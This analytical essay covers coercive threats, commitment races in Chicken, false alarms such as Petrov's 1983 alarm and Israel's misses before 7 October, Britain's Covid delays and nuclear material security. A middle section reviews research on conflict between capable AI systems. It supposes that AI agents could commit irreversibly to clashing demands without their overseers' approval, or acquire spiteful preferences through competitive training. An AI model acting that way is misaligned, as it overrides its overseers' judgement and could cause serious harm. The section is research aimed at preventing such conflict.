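Like a lost war, a failed threat is weak evidence of error. A threatener who stands to gain 10 from success and lose 5 from failure can fail almost two thirds of the time and still gain on average. Some challengers did not want to succeed. Austria's leaders hoped that Serbia would reject their ultimatum in July 1914, because they wanted an excuse for war. The failures also include partial compliance and bluffs that the challenger abandoned, so not all of them are threats that were carried out.

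The poor record of strong states may also be due to selection, because they choose to make different threats from weak states. Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, argues that power encourages a state to demand more. Suppose a small demand is worth 6 and the target accepts it 90% of the time, while a large demand is worth 10 and the target accepts it half the time. If refusal leads to a war worth −10 to a weak challenger, that challenger can expect 4.4 on average from the small demand and 0 from the large one. A strong challenger that would gain 4 from the war can expect 5.8 from the small demand and 7 from the large one. The strong challenger therefore makes the large demand and fails five times as often as the weak one, although each has chosen the demand with the higher expected value.

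Researchers have studied nuclear weapons more than other kinds of strength. *Standoffs*, which analyses more than 200 threats, also finds that nuclear states succeed no more often than others. It argues that threats to use the weapons are not credible when the challenger's survival is not at stake, because the consequences of using them would be too severe. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30%. They expect a nuclear advantage to help in crises where the two sides had not already taken the weapons into account. If a weak state defies an opponent it already knows has the bomb, mentioning the bomb again is unlikely to make it give way. States that gave way in advance never received a threat, so they are missing from the data.

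The figures for shows of force also need careful interpretation, because a state that sends troops probably cares more about the dispute to begin with. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox* uses over 124,000 archival documents to catalogue American presidents' threats and mobilisations since 1970, and its results challenge the usual view that costly signals make threats work.

We can't work out from averages like these how many threats were mistakes, but we can look at what one threatener expected. In the autumn of 1939 Stalin demanded islands, a naval base and part of the border region from Finland, to protect Leningrad from a German attack. According to Sechser, he thought the Finns would not dare to fight and that he could beat them easily if they did. He also wanted to avoid a war, which might distract him from Germany or bring in Britain and France, but he passed up several chances to accept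 Finnish counter-offers. The war that followed lasted more than three months and killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. Finland lost more land than Stalin had first demanded.

Stalin was clearly wrong about Finnish resistance. His decision was less clearly a mistake given his aims, because he got the land and had already shown how little he minded deaths. He would probably have accepted a smaller concession if he had foreseen that the war would damage his army's prestige just when he needed Germany to fear it. The Finns may have misjudged too, since they lost more by fighting than they would have by giving in, though they could not have been sure that Stalin would stop at his first demands.

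### Chicken and the race to commit

When both sides make commitments, the standard model is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare (drive straight on) or swerve. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a version in which, if one driver dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gets 5 and the one who swerves gets 1. Each gets 3 if both swerve and −9 if both dare.

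Let d be the chance that the other driver dares. Daring is worth 5 − 14d and swerving is worth 3 − 2d, so daring is better when d is below one sixth. If each driver believes d is 10%, both dare and crash. Each chose sensibly given his estimate of d, but that estimate was too low.

In a game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws away his steering wheel before the other does will win, because the other can then only swerve or crash. This gives both drivers a reason to commit early, and people who write about AI call the result the commitment races problem. Suppose winning is worth 5 to a driver, swerving is worth 1, and crashing is worth −9. If he first checks whether the other has committed, he will never crash, but checking takes time, and he thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will commit first. Checking is therefore worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3. Committing without checking, with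 a 10% chance that the other is doing the same, is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 9 = 3.6. So he commits without checking, and if the other driver reasons the same way, they crash.

A cleverer driver would realise that the other might be reasoning the same way, and would raise his estimate of d. This reduces his risk but does not eliminate it. In the equilibrium where neither driver can predict the other, each dares one sixth of the time and they crash once in 36 games. That may be tolerable for a single dispute over a border, but not for repeated disputes between nuclear powers.

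The two drivers could agree beforehand to toss a coin for who swerves, which would give them 3 each on average. But in the first example, each driver expects 3.6 from daring, so neither will accept the coin toss. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that people may fail to agree on a better outcome because they disagree about what would happen without an agreement. The drivers also have the same reason to bluff as the governments in Fearon's account.

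### Conflict between capable AI systems

These problems would remain even if the drivers were extremely intelligent. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, applies them to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems with broad abilities at least comparable to a person's. It examines why such systems would ever end up with one outcome when they would all prefer another available one. It assumes that each system maximises its expected utility, given its beliefs, and identifies three main causes of conflict.

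Two of the three causes of conflict are familiar from Fearon: private information that an actor has reasons to hide, and an inability to commit to a peaceful settlement. The third is miscoordination, as in the game of Chicken. Fearon left this out because he assumed the two sides would find a good equilibrium if one existed. Clifton assumes only that each side does its best given what it believes, so each can commit to a reasonable demand and find out too late that the demands are incompatible. He argues that the list is complete apart from a few implausible cases, such as an AI that refuses to cooperate because it fears others will punish cooperators.

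Conflict can also happen because somebody prefers it. A spiteful actor values its opponent's losses, and an unforgiving one would rather punish its opponent forever than accept less than it demanded. Clifton thinks preferences this extreme are unlikely, but milder versions would make the other causes worse by leaving fewer settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. Training could produce such preferences by accident. If developers keep whichever AI scores highest relative to its rivals, a system that gives up 1 point to make a rival lose 3 has an advantage.

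Miscoordination and private information mostly belong in the competence gap, and spite belongs in the values gap. An inability to commit fits neither well.

#### Why more ability may not be enough

AI systems might solve some of these problems in ways that people can't. They could let others inspect copies of themselves to prove what they intend, or jointly build a successor that would enforce a treaty. Clifton gives several reasons why this may not happen in time. Systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can build a transparent successor. A system that stopped to make itself transparent might fall behind its rivals. Very complex systems might find it too hard to verify what others would do. Even if a system could see all of the others' existing commitments, it would not know what commitments they were about to make.

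Making commitments more credible could increase conflict. Suppose 100 actors could each threaten somebody, with a gain of 10 and a cost of 5 as before. If targets doubt the threats and yield only 20% of the time, nobody makes one. If a new way of committing raises that to 60%, all 100 make threats, and 40 of them have to carry them out. If commitments were perfectly credible and every target yielded, no threats would be carried out, although the targets would lose a great deal. Clifton reports that some of the Center on Long-Term Risk's internal modelling supports the concern that more credible commitments could increase conflict, but gives no details.

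An intent-aligned AI, one that tries to do what its overseer wants, could still blunder into a conflict that the overseer would reject. It might be bad at bargaining, or misunderstand how much risk the overseer would accept. Asking the overseer would often prevent this, but the overseer might give a bad answer, and in a fast crisis there might be no time to ask. Later AI systems may understand bargaining much better than we do, but we can leave the whole problem to them only if they reach that understanding before anyone makes an irreversible commitment. Clifton therefore suggests a manual for overseers on what kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or discourage in their AI.

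### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is meant to make threats harmless when they are carried out, even if people still misjudge when to make them. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, a businessman who lets an AI agent make decisions for him. A rival, Alice, might threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob instructs his agent to care exactly as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about those advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same and is just as likely to work, but if the agent refuses and she carries it out, Bob loses nothing.

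The surrogate goal would not correct the threatener's mistaken belief in the earlier example that q was 0.6, so the threatener would still lose 2 on average. The target would still lose 2 from the times it yields, but it would avoid the loss of 24 from being punished, which was most of the harm.

The idea has several weaknesses. Alice has to believe that the agent cares about burned money, or she will go back to threatening to run the advertisements. She also has no reason to switch, because both threats work equally well. Bob could give her one by making his agent less willing to yield to real threats, but then she may end up running the advertisements if she hasn't noticed the surrogate goal. A spiteful Alice would prefer to hurt Bob. She might also find burning her own money more acceptable than ruining somebody's business, so the surrogate goal could attract threats that shame or the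 law would otherwise have prevented.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can follow such a goal, and they know of no earlier experiment on the subject. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. They compared how often a model gave in to the threats to burn money with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary threats.

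Simply explaining the surrogate goal to the model worked badly. Fine-tuning (training the model further on examples) worked best, and a three-step method with a separate prompt for each step came a close second. The model first checks whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money. If it does, the model rewrites the threat as an ordinary one, then responds to the rewritten version. The last prompt mentions neither surrogate goals nor burning money, because the model might give in less often if it knew the threat was harmless.

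The surrogate goal should also leave behaviour unrelated to threats unchanged. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn for reasons other than a threat, the three-step method changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1–5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. Overall, the three-step method looks like the better one, but GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that its three-step results covered only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

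The preliminary trials are also evidence of how badly language models can handle threats. Some models seemed never to give in. Others gave in to pointless threats, such as to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas, as often as to real ones, until Oesterheld and colleagues added instructions against it. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were old by the time the results appeared, so newer ones may do better. A harder problem is that no threatener in the experiment had to decide whether to trust the agent. The scenarios also allowed only two responses, giving in or refusing, whereas a real target might call the police or run its own advertisements.

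### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of what game theorists call safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds however the players would otherwise have behaved, so they can accept it without agreeing on who would have won. Giving two people $5 each instead of letting them play Chicken would not generally qualify. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) explains that whether the $5 is better than playing can depend on how they would have played.

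Making a crash less harmful can make crashes more frequent. In the game above, suppose a crash leaves each driver with −2 instead of −9, and nothing else changes. Daring is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the other driver dares is below 40%, rather than below one sixth, so the drivers would crash more often. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this by changing all the payoffs in proportion.

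Sauerberg and Oesterheld consider a case in which the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. The second driver would never choose to concede, since swerving is always better for him. But conceding produces a total of 8, while every other outcome produces 6 or less, and the drivers can share the difference.

The two players first sign a binding agreement. Each then secretly writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and the agreement determines what they do once they reveal their choices. If the first writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays him 3, leaving the first with 5 and the second with 3. If both write "dare", a random draw makes them crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise, so each gets −2 on average.

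| What they write | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both "dare" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First "dare", second "swerve" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First "swerve", second "dare" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. Daring is still better only if the other driver's chance of daring is below one sixth, so neither driver has a reason to become more or less aggressive. Neither is worse off in any row, and a driver who is sure he would have won can sign as readily as one who fears a crash.

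The guarantee depends on people playing two games with the same structure in the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) formally assumes this for games from which the clearly bad options have been removed. The assumption is reasonable for a program that only compares expected payoffs, but a frightened politician might well behave differently when the worst outcome is −2 instead of −9.

The drivers also need a surplus to share. In the version of Chicken without the option to concede, every outcome except the crash already totals 6, so payments between the drivers can't raise the total. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that the drivers always avoid the crash but sell an outsider a contract that pays 24 if both write "dare". The drivers would share the sale price whatever happened. If both wrote "dare", the payout would leave each with −9, as in the original game, but they would lose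 money instead of wrecking a car.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) offers an approach that deals more directly with incompatible commitments. Each player hands its decisions to a computer program. If the programs' original demands would clash, the programs "renegotiate" to an outcome that is better for both players. Governments could write something similar into a treaty, but it would be much harder for them than for two programs to prove in advance that they would follow it.

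Finally, when there are many safe improvements, the players may disagree about which to choose. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games at each of seven sizes and found that allowing payments made safe improvements available much more often. Payments also tended to make it harder to agree on one, because any money one player gains from a payment is lost by the other. Two players who each insist on their favourite improvement are again playing Chicken, though if they fail to agree they are no worse off than when they started.

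## How warnings are missed and false alarms believed

A ruler who never threatens anybody still has to decide how to respond to evidence of an approaching danger, such as a radar signal or a cluster of sick patients. He can ignore a warning that turns out to be true, or act on one that turns out to be false. Trying harder to avoid one error makes him more likely to commit the other.

### When to act on a warning

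Let C_M be the cost of a miss, meaning the harm that acting would have prevented. Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm, meaning the harm that acting does when there is no danger. If the probability of danger is p, waiting costs p × C_M on average and acting costs (1 − p) × C_F. Acting is better when

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

Suppose a general hears that an enemy may raid a border town at dawn. Waking the garrison needlessly does 1 unit of harm, and leaving it asleep during a raid does 1,000. He should wake it if the chance of a raid is above 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. When the chance is only slightly higher than that, nearly all his alarms will be false, but he will still be right to raise them.

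For a nuclear launch, by contrast, a false alarm is worse than a miss. Leaders who launch on a false alarm start a nuclear war. If the attack is real, launching does not save the people under the incoming warheads, so the only harm from a miss is that the country retaliates later with fewer missiles. If a false alarm does 100 times as much harm as a miss, leaders should launch only when they are more than 99% sure the attack is real.

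A ruler's aims also affect how he responds to warnings, because he weighs the costs of false alarms and missed warnings by his own standards. Suppose closing a port needlessly costs 10 and leaving it open to an epidemic costs 100. A ruler who gives both costs full weight should close the port once the chance of an epidemic passes about 9%. A ruler who gives the victims a tenth of that weight will wait until the chance passes 50%. If both correctly put the chance at 30%, the first closes the port and the second leaves it open, and neither has made an error by his own standards.

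### Why most alarms are false

Rulers can also get p badly wrong, even with excellent equipment. Suppose the probability of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, and a sensor detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm on 0.1% of quiet days. In ten million days there will be about 100 attacks. The sensor will detect about 99 of them and give about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms will be for real attacks.

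That is ten times the chance that would justify the general waking his garrison, but far too low to justify launching a missile. If a second sensor with the same error rates also gives an alarm, the chance of an attack rises to about 91%, but only if the two sensors fail for unrelated reasons. When the same sunlight can fool two satellites, alarms from both are not much stronger evidence than an alarm from one.

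The same alarm is more credible in a crisis, because an attack is already more likely. If the chance of an attack that day is 1 in 1,000, a single alarm raises it to about 50%. False alarms are therefore most dangerous when relations are already bad, because sensible people then have good reason to believe them.

### The Soviet alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. Relations with the West were tense, and the United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). A computer reported a missile launch from American territory and, a few minutes later, several more. Petrov's crew found no fault in the equipment or software, but they could not see any missiles in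 the satellite's picture. Petrov reported that the alarm was false.

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives three reasons for Petrov's judgement that the alarm was false. Petrov thought a surprise attack was unlikely, even in that tense autumn. He expected a real American attack to involve far more missiles. He also knew that the system, which had entered service only the previous December, was unreliable. These reasons correspond in order to the three numbers in the sensor example: the chance of an attack that day, the chance of that signal if there was an attack, and the chance of a false alarm. An official commission reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

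NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* repeats the popular account that Petrov may have prevented an all-out nuclear war. Podvig thinks a catastrophe was extremely unlikely whatever Petrov had said. The computer had already sent the alarm up the chain automatically, and three more command centres stood between Petrov and any decision. At worst, he argues, the leadership would have issued a "preliminary command", which switches on the channels for sending a launch order. Chatham House, a British research institute, also says the alarm could have led to this command. The General Staff would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before any launch.

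The Soviet Union had chosen this procedure. In the late 1960s a high-level commission recommended absorbing an attack and then retaliating, partly because Soviet radars detected incoming missiles too late to leave much time for a decision. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 American targets. The ability to retaliate after an attack made a missed warning much less dangerous, so the leadership could insist on better evidence than a satellite could provide.

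Podvig makes a strong case about procedure but a weaker one about what frightened men would have done. His evidence comes mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. In an earlier post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), he admits that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had kept quiet or confirmed the attack. He also writes that the American system, unlike the Soviet one, is designed to launch on warning, so the Soviet safeguards offer no reassurance about a false alarm in the United States. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has mentioned launching on reliable data about incoming missiles, though Podvig suspects the underlying procedure has not changed much.

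Soviet officers were used to disbelieving alarms. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training programme to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The programme sent an alarm about a missile attack from China to every command centre up to the General Staff, and the early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s a fault sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed. The officers' scepticism was useful because every alarm was false, but it would have been much less useful in a real attack.

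### Israel before 7 October 2023

Israeli intelligence officers were sceptical of warnings before Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023. The attack killed about 1,200 people, according to the BBC's *Israel's military failed to protect civilians*. JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures* puts the number of attackers at about 5,500. They came through 114 breaches in the border fence, starting at 6:29 in the morning.

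Israel already had Hamas's plan for such an attack, which Israeli officers called Jericho Wall. News accounts of the army's investigations date Israel's acquisition of the plan to either 2022 (JNS) or 2018 (Ynetnews' *How Hamas outsmarted Israel*). According to Ynetnews, intelligence officers dismissed the plan as unrealistic. Hamas encouraged this view by publicly seeking a ceasefire while it prepared. But a sergeant in military intelligence told senior officers, in an email quoted by the American research institute IDA, that Hamas had practised the operation and that it was "no longer a plan only on paper".

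More warnings came in the last hours. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* describes how officers found an innocent explanation for each, usually that something similar had happened before. For example, people in Gaza activated 45 Israeli SIM cards over the last day and a half. Michigan Public (2025) reports, from a published summary by the Shin Bet security service, that agents discounted this because a similar number had been activated at the same time a year earlier. At 3:03 a.m. the Shin Bet warned other agencies of possible "Hamas offensive activity", and after 4:30 it sent a team south, but the team was far too small. The offices of the prime minister and defence minister heard about the signs during the night, but nobody woke either minister.

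Comparing the SIM cards with the previous year was sensible, since a signal that also appears on quiet nights is weak evidence. Combining five weak signs was harder. Suppose the chance of an attack that night was 1 in 10,000 and each sign was four times as likely before an attack as on an ordinary night. One sign raises the chance to 0.04%, too low to justify even waking the garrison in the earlier example. Five unrelated signs raise it to about 9%. But if a single Hamas exercise could have produced all five, together they are little stronger as evidence than one, and ignoring them might have been reasonable.

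This question would have mattered much less if the officers had taken Jericho Wall seriously. Had they initially put the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000, one sign would have raised it to 0.4%, enough to justify waking the garrison. So their biggest mistake was probably their earlier dismissal of the plan. According to Israel National News, a later review committee reached a similar view, finding that the army had good intelligence before the attack but failed to analyse it properly. In the terms used here, the officers had the facts but still held false beliefs about Hamas, and they also failed to take easy precautions in case they were wrong.

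Israel chose to accept some of its exposure. LBC's *IDF admits complete failure* describes a strategy of living with the threat from Gaza rather than eliminating it, in the belief that there would be warning of any attack. A government can reasonably prefer an uneasy border to a war. But Israel's leaders plainly did not want the attack, and would have posted a stronger guard if they had known how unreliable the warning would be. Their failure therefore belongs in the competence gap. Hamas intended the harm, so its part came from its aims. Changing either Hamas's aims or Israel's beliefs could have prevented most of the deaths.

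### Britain and Covid-19

An epidemic usually gives longer warning than an invasion, but it becomes harder to stop with each day of delay. Hallett calls February 2020 "a lost month" in *Module 2 Report*, her statement publishing the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's second report in November 2025. Scientists already knew that the virus was causing more serious illness in China than the official figures showed, and that it had spread abroad. All four governments in the United Kingdom knew that in a reasonable worst case it could infect up to 80% of the population. openDemocracy reports that the epidemic modeller Graham Medley told the Inquiry it was clear by the end of February that the health service would be overwhelmed.

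Ministers did not know how far the virus had spread, because Britain had few tests and poor surveillance. The health department also told them that the country was well prepared, an assurance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* calls misleading. By 13 March it was clear that there were several times as many cases as ministers had thought. The government advised people to limit their contacts on 16 March and imposed a lockdown on 23 March.

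In February a minister could reasonably have hesitated over a lockdown, which would do great harm if the danger proved small. Expanding testing and planning restrictions would have done very little harm by comparison, so even a modest chance of disaster justified them. Hallett found that none of the four governments had planned for a possible lockdown. That failure was a clearer error than the date of the lockdown, and criticism of it relies less on hindsight.

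#### What a week's delay cost

The Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that this would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The estimate comes from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, by Knock and colleagues. In their model, locking down a week earlier cuts deaths up to 1 July from 48,600 to 25,600, while locking down a week later raises them to 132,800. A week matters this much because infections were growing exponentially. If they double every three and a half days, they quadruple in a week.

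Even if the model is right, its estimate is uncertain. The 95% interval for deaths with an earlier lockdown runs from 15,900 to 38,400, so locking down earlier could have prevented about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths. Knock and colleagues also note that it could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn restrictions had come earlier too.

In February 2026 *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, from Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation, criticised the Inquiry's executive summary for claiming that modelling had "established" the reduction. The regulator had also checked with Neil Ferguson, who gave the Inquiry the estimate, and learned that the model put both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The 23,000 figure therefore assumes voluntary measures on 9 March and a lockdown on 16 March. A lockdown on 16 March without the earlier measures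 would presumably have saved fewer people.

In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah replied for the Inquiry. He accepted that the word "established" was too definitive, but said that Hallett's conclusion rested on all the evidence and still stood. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* uses a separate model and estimates an even larger reduction, 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June, but it too moves voluntary and compulsory measures together.

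Some critics doubt that lockdowns did much. UnHerd (2025) cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of others, in which lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by just over 3% on average. That average covers many lockdowns, so it doesn't show how much difference locking down a week earlier would have made in March 2020, when cases were growing fast. The underlying disagreement is over how much people would have cut their contacts without a lockdown. If fear would have kept them at home anyway, the models overestimate the effect of the government's measures. There is still a good case for acting earlier, because earlier advice might have changed behaviour sooner, but the figure of 23,000 is too exact to rely on.

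#### Did preparedness help?

Britain had a reputation for being well prepared, but it suffered one of the highest death rates in the world in the first wave. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on capacities such as laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency planning, had ranked the United Kingdom second, behind the United States. In her first report, published in July 2024, Hallett called the belief that Britain was among the best-prepared countries "dangerously mistaken", the Morning Star reports.

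Data from one country cannot show whether such scores predict deaths, and comparing many countries can easily mislead, because Covid was much more dangerous for old people. Suppose it kills 5% of infected people over 70 and 0.1% of everyone else. If everyone caught it, a country with 20% of its people over 70 would lose about 1.1% of its population, and a country with 5% over 70 would lose about 0.35%. The older country could halve its infections through better preparation and still have more deaths per head. Rich countries tend to have older populations and better laboratories, so a fair test has to adjust for age. It also has to allow for countries that fail to count many of their dead.

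Trust is another complication, because restrictions work only if people follow them. Hallett found that rule-breaking by ministers and their advisers undermined public confidence, an effect that a count of laboratories would not measure. But even if countries with more trust had fewer infections, it would be hard to know whether trust was the reason, since people also tend to trust governments that perform well.

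Britain's high preparedness score seems to have overstated its capacity as well as the government's readiness to use it. The Inquiry found that testing and surveillance were inadequate, so Britain's failures can be only partly explained by the argument that preparedness scores measure capacity, which governments may fail to use. The four parts of the United Kingdom offer some support for that argument. They had broadly similar resources, but in the autumn of 2020 Scotland controlled outbreaks quickly with strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown. Wales had the highest death rate of the four from August to December, even after adjustment for age.

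### Hindsight and priorities

Investigators usually start from a disaster and look back for warnings of it, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were. To judge an officer who ignored one, we would need to know how many similar warnings came to nothing. The Soviet record is unusually helpful because it includes false alarms that would have been forgotten if historians had looked only at attacks. There is no comparable public count of Israeli warnings about raids that never happened.

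An officer may be wrong to ignore a warning even after a long run of false alarms. Suppose that only one warning in 200 is true, that responding to a false one does 1 unit of harm, and that missing the true one does 1,000. An officer who ignores all 200 will be right 199 times but suffer 1,000 units of harm, compared with 199 if he responds to them all. But after a hundred false alarms, his soldiers may stop responding and his superiors may pass him over for promotion. An officer who cares about his career may therefore keep quiet about a warning even if he has judged the odds correctly.

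Ministers may also hesitate because of what they value. The Institute for Government's *Decision making in a crisis* (2020) found that British ministers were reluctant to accept the social and economic harm of a lockdown until the danger to the health service became clear. It is hard to tell how much of their hesitation in March 2020 came from these priorities and how much from ignorance, because they were short of both data and time.

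The autumn of 2020 is a better test. By then ministers had more testing, better data and the experience of the first wave, and scientists had long predicted a second. Despite warnings, the UK government imposed only weak restrictions in England. Hallett thinks a short lockdown in late September or early October could have made the November lockdown shorter, or conceivably unnecessary. If she is right, the delay was an error by almost anybody's aims. Perhaps ministers gave more weight to businesses and personal freedom than their advisers did, but in that case even a minister who cared only about businesses would have had good reason to act sooner.

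## How weapons of mass destruction reach non-state groups

A government can fail to notice a small group trying to get a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Such a group rarely makes everything itself. It needs material, equipment or expertise that some government owns or regulates, and enough time to use them before the police intervene. If it succeeds, its aims explain why it attacked, but the government's part may be a mistake, as Israel's was in the conventional Hamas attack of October 2023.

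### The links in the chain

A government has several chances to stop a non-state group from getting and using weapons of mass destruction. It can secure dangerous material and knowledge, vet the people with legitimate access to them, and control what companies sell abroad. If material or knowledge gets out anyway, the government can still detect the group or stop a shipment or attack already under way. At each step, a government may let the group proceed, either by mistake or on purpose.

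| Link | A government's error | A government's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Custody | Nobody notices that stock is missing | It gives material to an allied group |
| Insiders | Vetting passes a corrupt employee | It protects a well-connected official who sells secrets |
| Export control | Customs officers don't recognise what the parts are for | It allows the sale to please an ally or a manufacturer |
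| Detection | Police misread the evidence | It shelters the group because they share an enemy |
| Interdiction | One agency fails to pass on a tip in time | It lets a shipment go to see where it ends up |

Many decisions fall between the two columns. A finance minister who cuts the guards' pay, for example, knowingly accepts some risk of theft but may badly underestimate it.

Insiders have played a part in nearly all documented thefts and acts of sabotage at nuclear sites, according to *5 Data Points You Should Know from the 2026 NTI Index* (NTI, 2026). Yet only 26 of the 50 countries and areas with nuclear facilities or weapons-usable material require staff to report suspicious activity. In 2014, sabotage at the Doel power station in Belgium shut down a reactor and caused about €30 million of damage. A seven-year investigation concluded that an insider was responsible but did not find enough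 evidence to charge anyone. A reporting rule costs little, and no government wants its own power stations sabotaged, so the missing rules look more like neglect than deliberate policy.

### Why small lapses add up

Let p be the chance that one site loses dangerous material in one year, and let n be the number of site-years, meaning sites multiplied by years. If losses are independent of each other, the chance of at least one is

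1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 100 sites has a 0.01% chance of a loss each year, the chance of at least one loss over 20 years is about 18%. If the yearly chance at each site is 0.1%, it is about 86%.

The manager of a single site would barely notice the difference. Over the same 20 years, his own chance of a loss rises from 0.2% to 2%. If he cuts the guards to save money, he will most likely retire without a loss, so experience will not teach him that the cut was a mistake.

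The figures are illustrative. Nobody knows p, because losses are rare and secret, and some are never discovered. p must also differ greatly between sites. If p were 1% at ten of the hundred sites and zero at the rest, the chance of at least one loss would still be about 87%, but a government could remove the whole risk by fixing those ten.

Independence is doubtful too, because one cause can weaken many sites at once. Suppose sites lose material only when a state collapses, the chance of a collapse is 1% a year, and each site then has a 10% chance of a loss. The average p is still 0.1%, and the expected number of losses over 20 years is still two, but the chance of at least one loss falls from about 86% to 18%. If the collapse comes, around ten sites lose material together.

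Most losses of weapons material don't lead to an attack. Suppose one in 20 reaches a group that wants to use the material, police miss such a group half the time, one group in ten can make a weapon that works, and nobody intercepts the weapon half the time. Then one loss in 800 ends in an attack. Halving any of these rates halves the risk, so a country with bad guards can partly make up for them with good detectives, though a bankrupt state may be unable to pay either.

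### The official count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counted 4,626 incidents from 1993 to the end of 2025 in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside official control, according to NEI Magazine. The agency considers 359 of them certainly or probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, and 3,147 probably unconnected. The other 1,120 are in a group that the IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)* defines as cases where the reporting government gave too little information to tell. The share that involved trafficking or malicious use could therefore be between about 8% and 32%.

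Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) reports that most of the stolen or missing items were radioactive sources used in industry or medicine, which thieves may want for their resale or scrap value rather than for bombs. Almost 55% of the 730 thefts and attempted thefts happened during authorised transport, a risk that a calculation based on sites leaves out.

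The IAEA's count of reported incidents does not show how much weapons-usable material is missing, or whether trafficking is getting worse. Governments report voluntarily, and they would not report material they had sold on purpose or thefts they had never noticed. In 2025, 34 of the 145 participating countries reported 236 incidents, up from 147 the year before, but the IAEA attributes the rise to late reports of older cases. Better policing can also raise the count while thefts fall. For example, a country that detected and reported 30 of 100 thefts one year and 42 of 70 the next would add 12 more incidents to the count, despite having 30 fewer thefts.

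### Soviet stockpiles after 1991

The collapse of the Soviet Union was the kind of shock that can cause losses at many sites at once. Its nuclear weapons were left in four countries, and guards and scientists at its weapons sites sometimes went months without pay. In 1992 an engineer at the Luch institute near Moscow took home about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a little at a time. No one at the institute noticed it was missing, and the police caught him by accident.

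Russia's leaders did not want to lose this material, and they broadly knew it was in danger. Their main problem was execution, because they could not pay for the security they wanted. American money helped much more than advice alone would have. Under a programme that Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar got through Congress in late 1991, the United States paid for safer storage and transport and helped to dismantle missiles. Related programmes found civilian work for weapons scientists. In 1994 an American team flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan, with the Kazakh government's agreement, and by the end of 1996 Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent their warheads to Russia.

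There is no good evidence that any group ever got a nuclear weapon, or enough material for one, from these stockpiles. The programmes probably helped, but it is hard to know how much. There may have been few serious buyers, many unpaid guards stayed at their posts, and the most chaotic years came before most of the new security was in place.

Governments have since given up some of this protection. Russia and the United States hold 79% of the world's weapons-usable nuclear material, and the *Nuclear Security Index* (NTI 2026) finds that security conditions have deteriorated badly in both. Conditions worsened in Russia mainly because it suspended international cooperation and produced more material, and in the United States mainly because the nuclear regulator became less independent. The two countries founded an initiative against nuclear terrorism in 2006, which grew to 89 members but paused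 after Russia invaded Ukraine. Its American-backed successor does not include Russia, China or India (NTI 2026).

Both governments put other aims first, and neither was trying to help terrorists. It is unclear whether they also misjudged the danger. An index of this kind mostly measures rules and institutions, and Britain's high score for pandemic preparedness before Covid is a reason to be cautious about relying on it.

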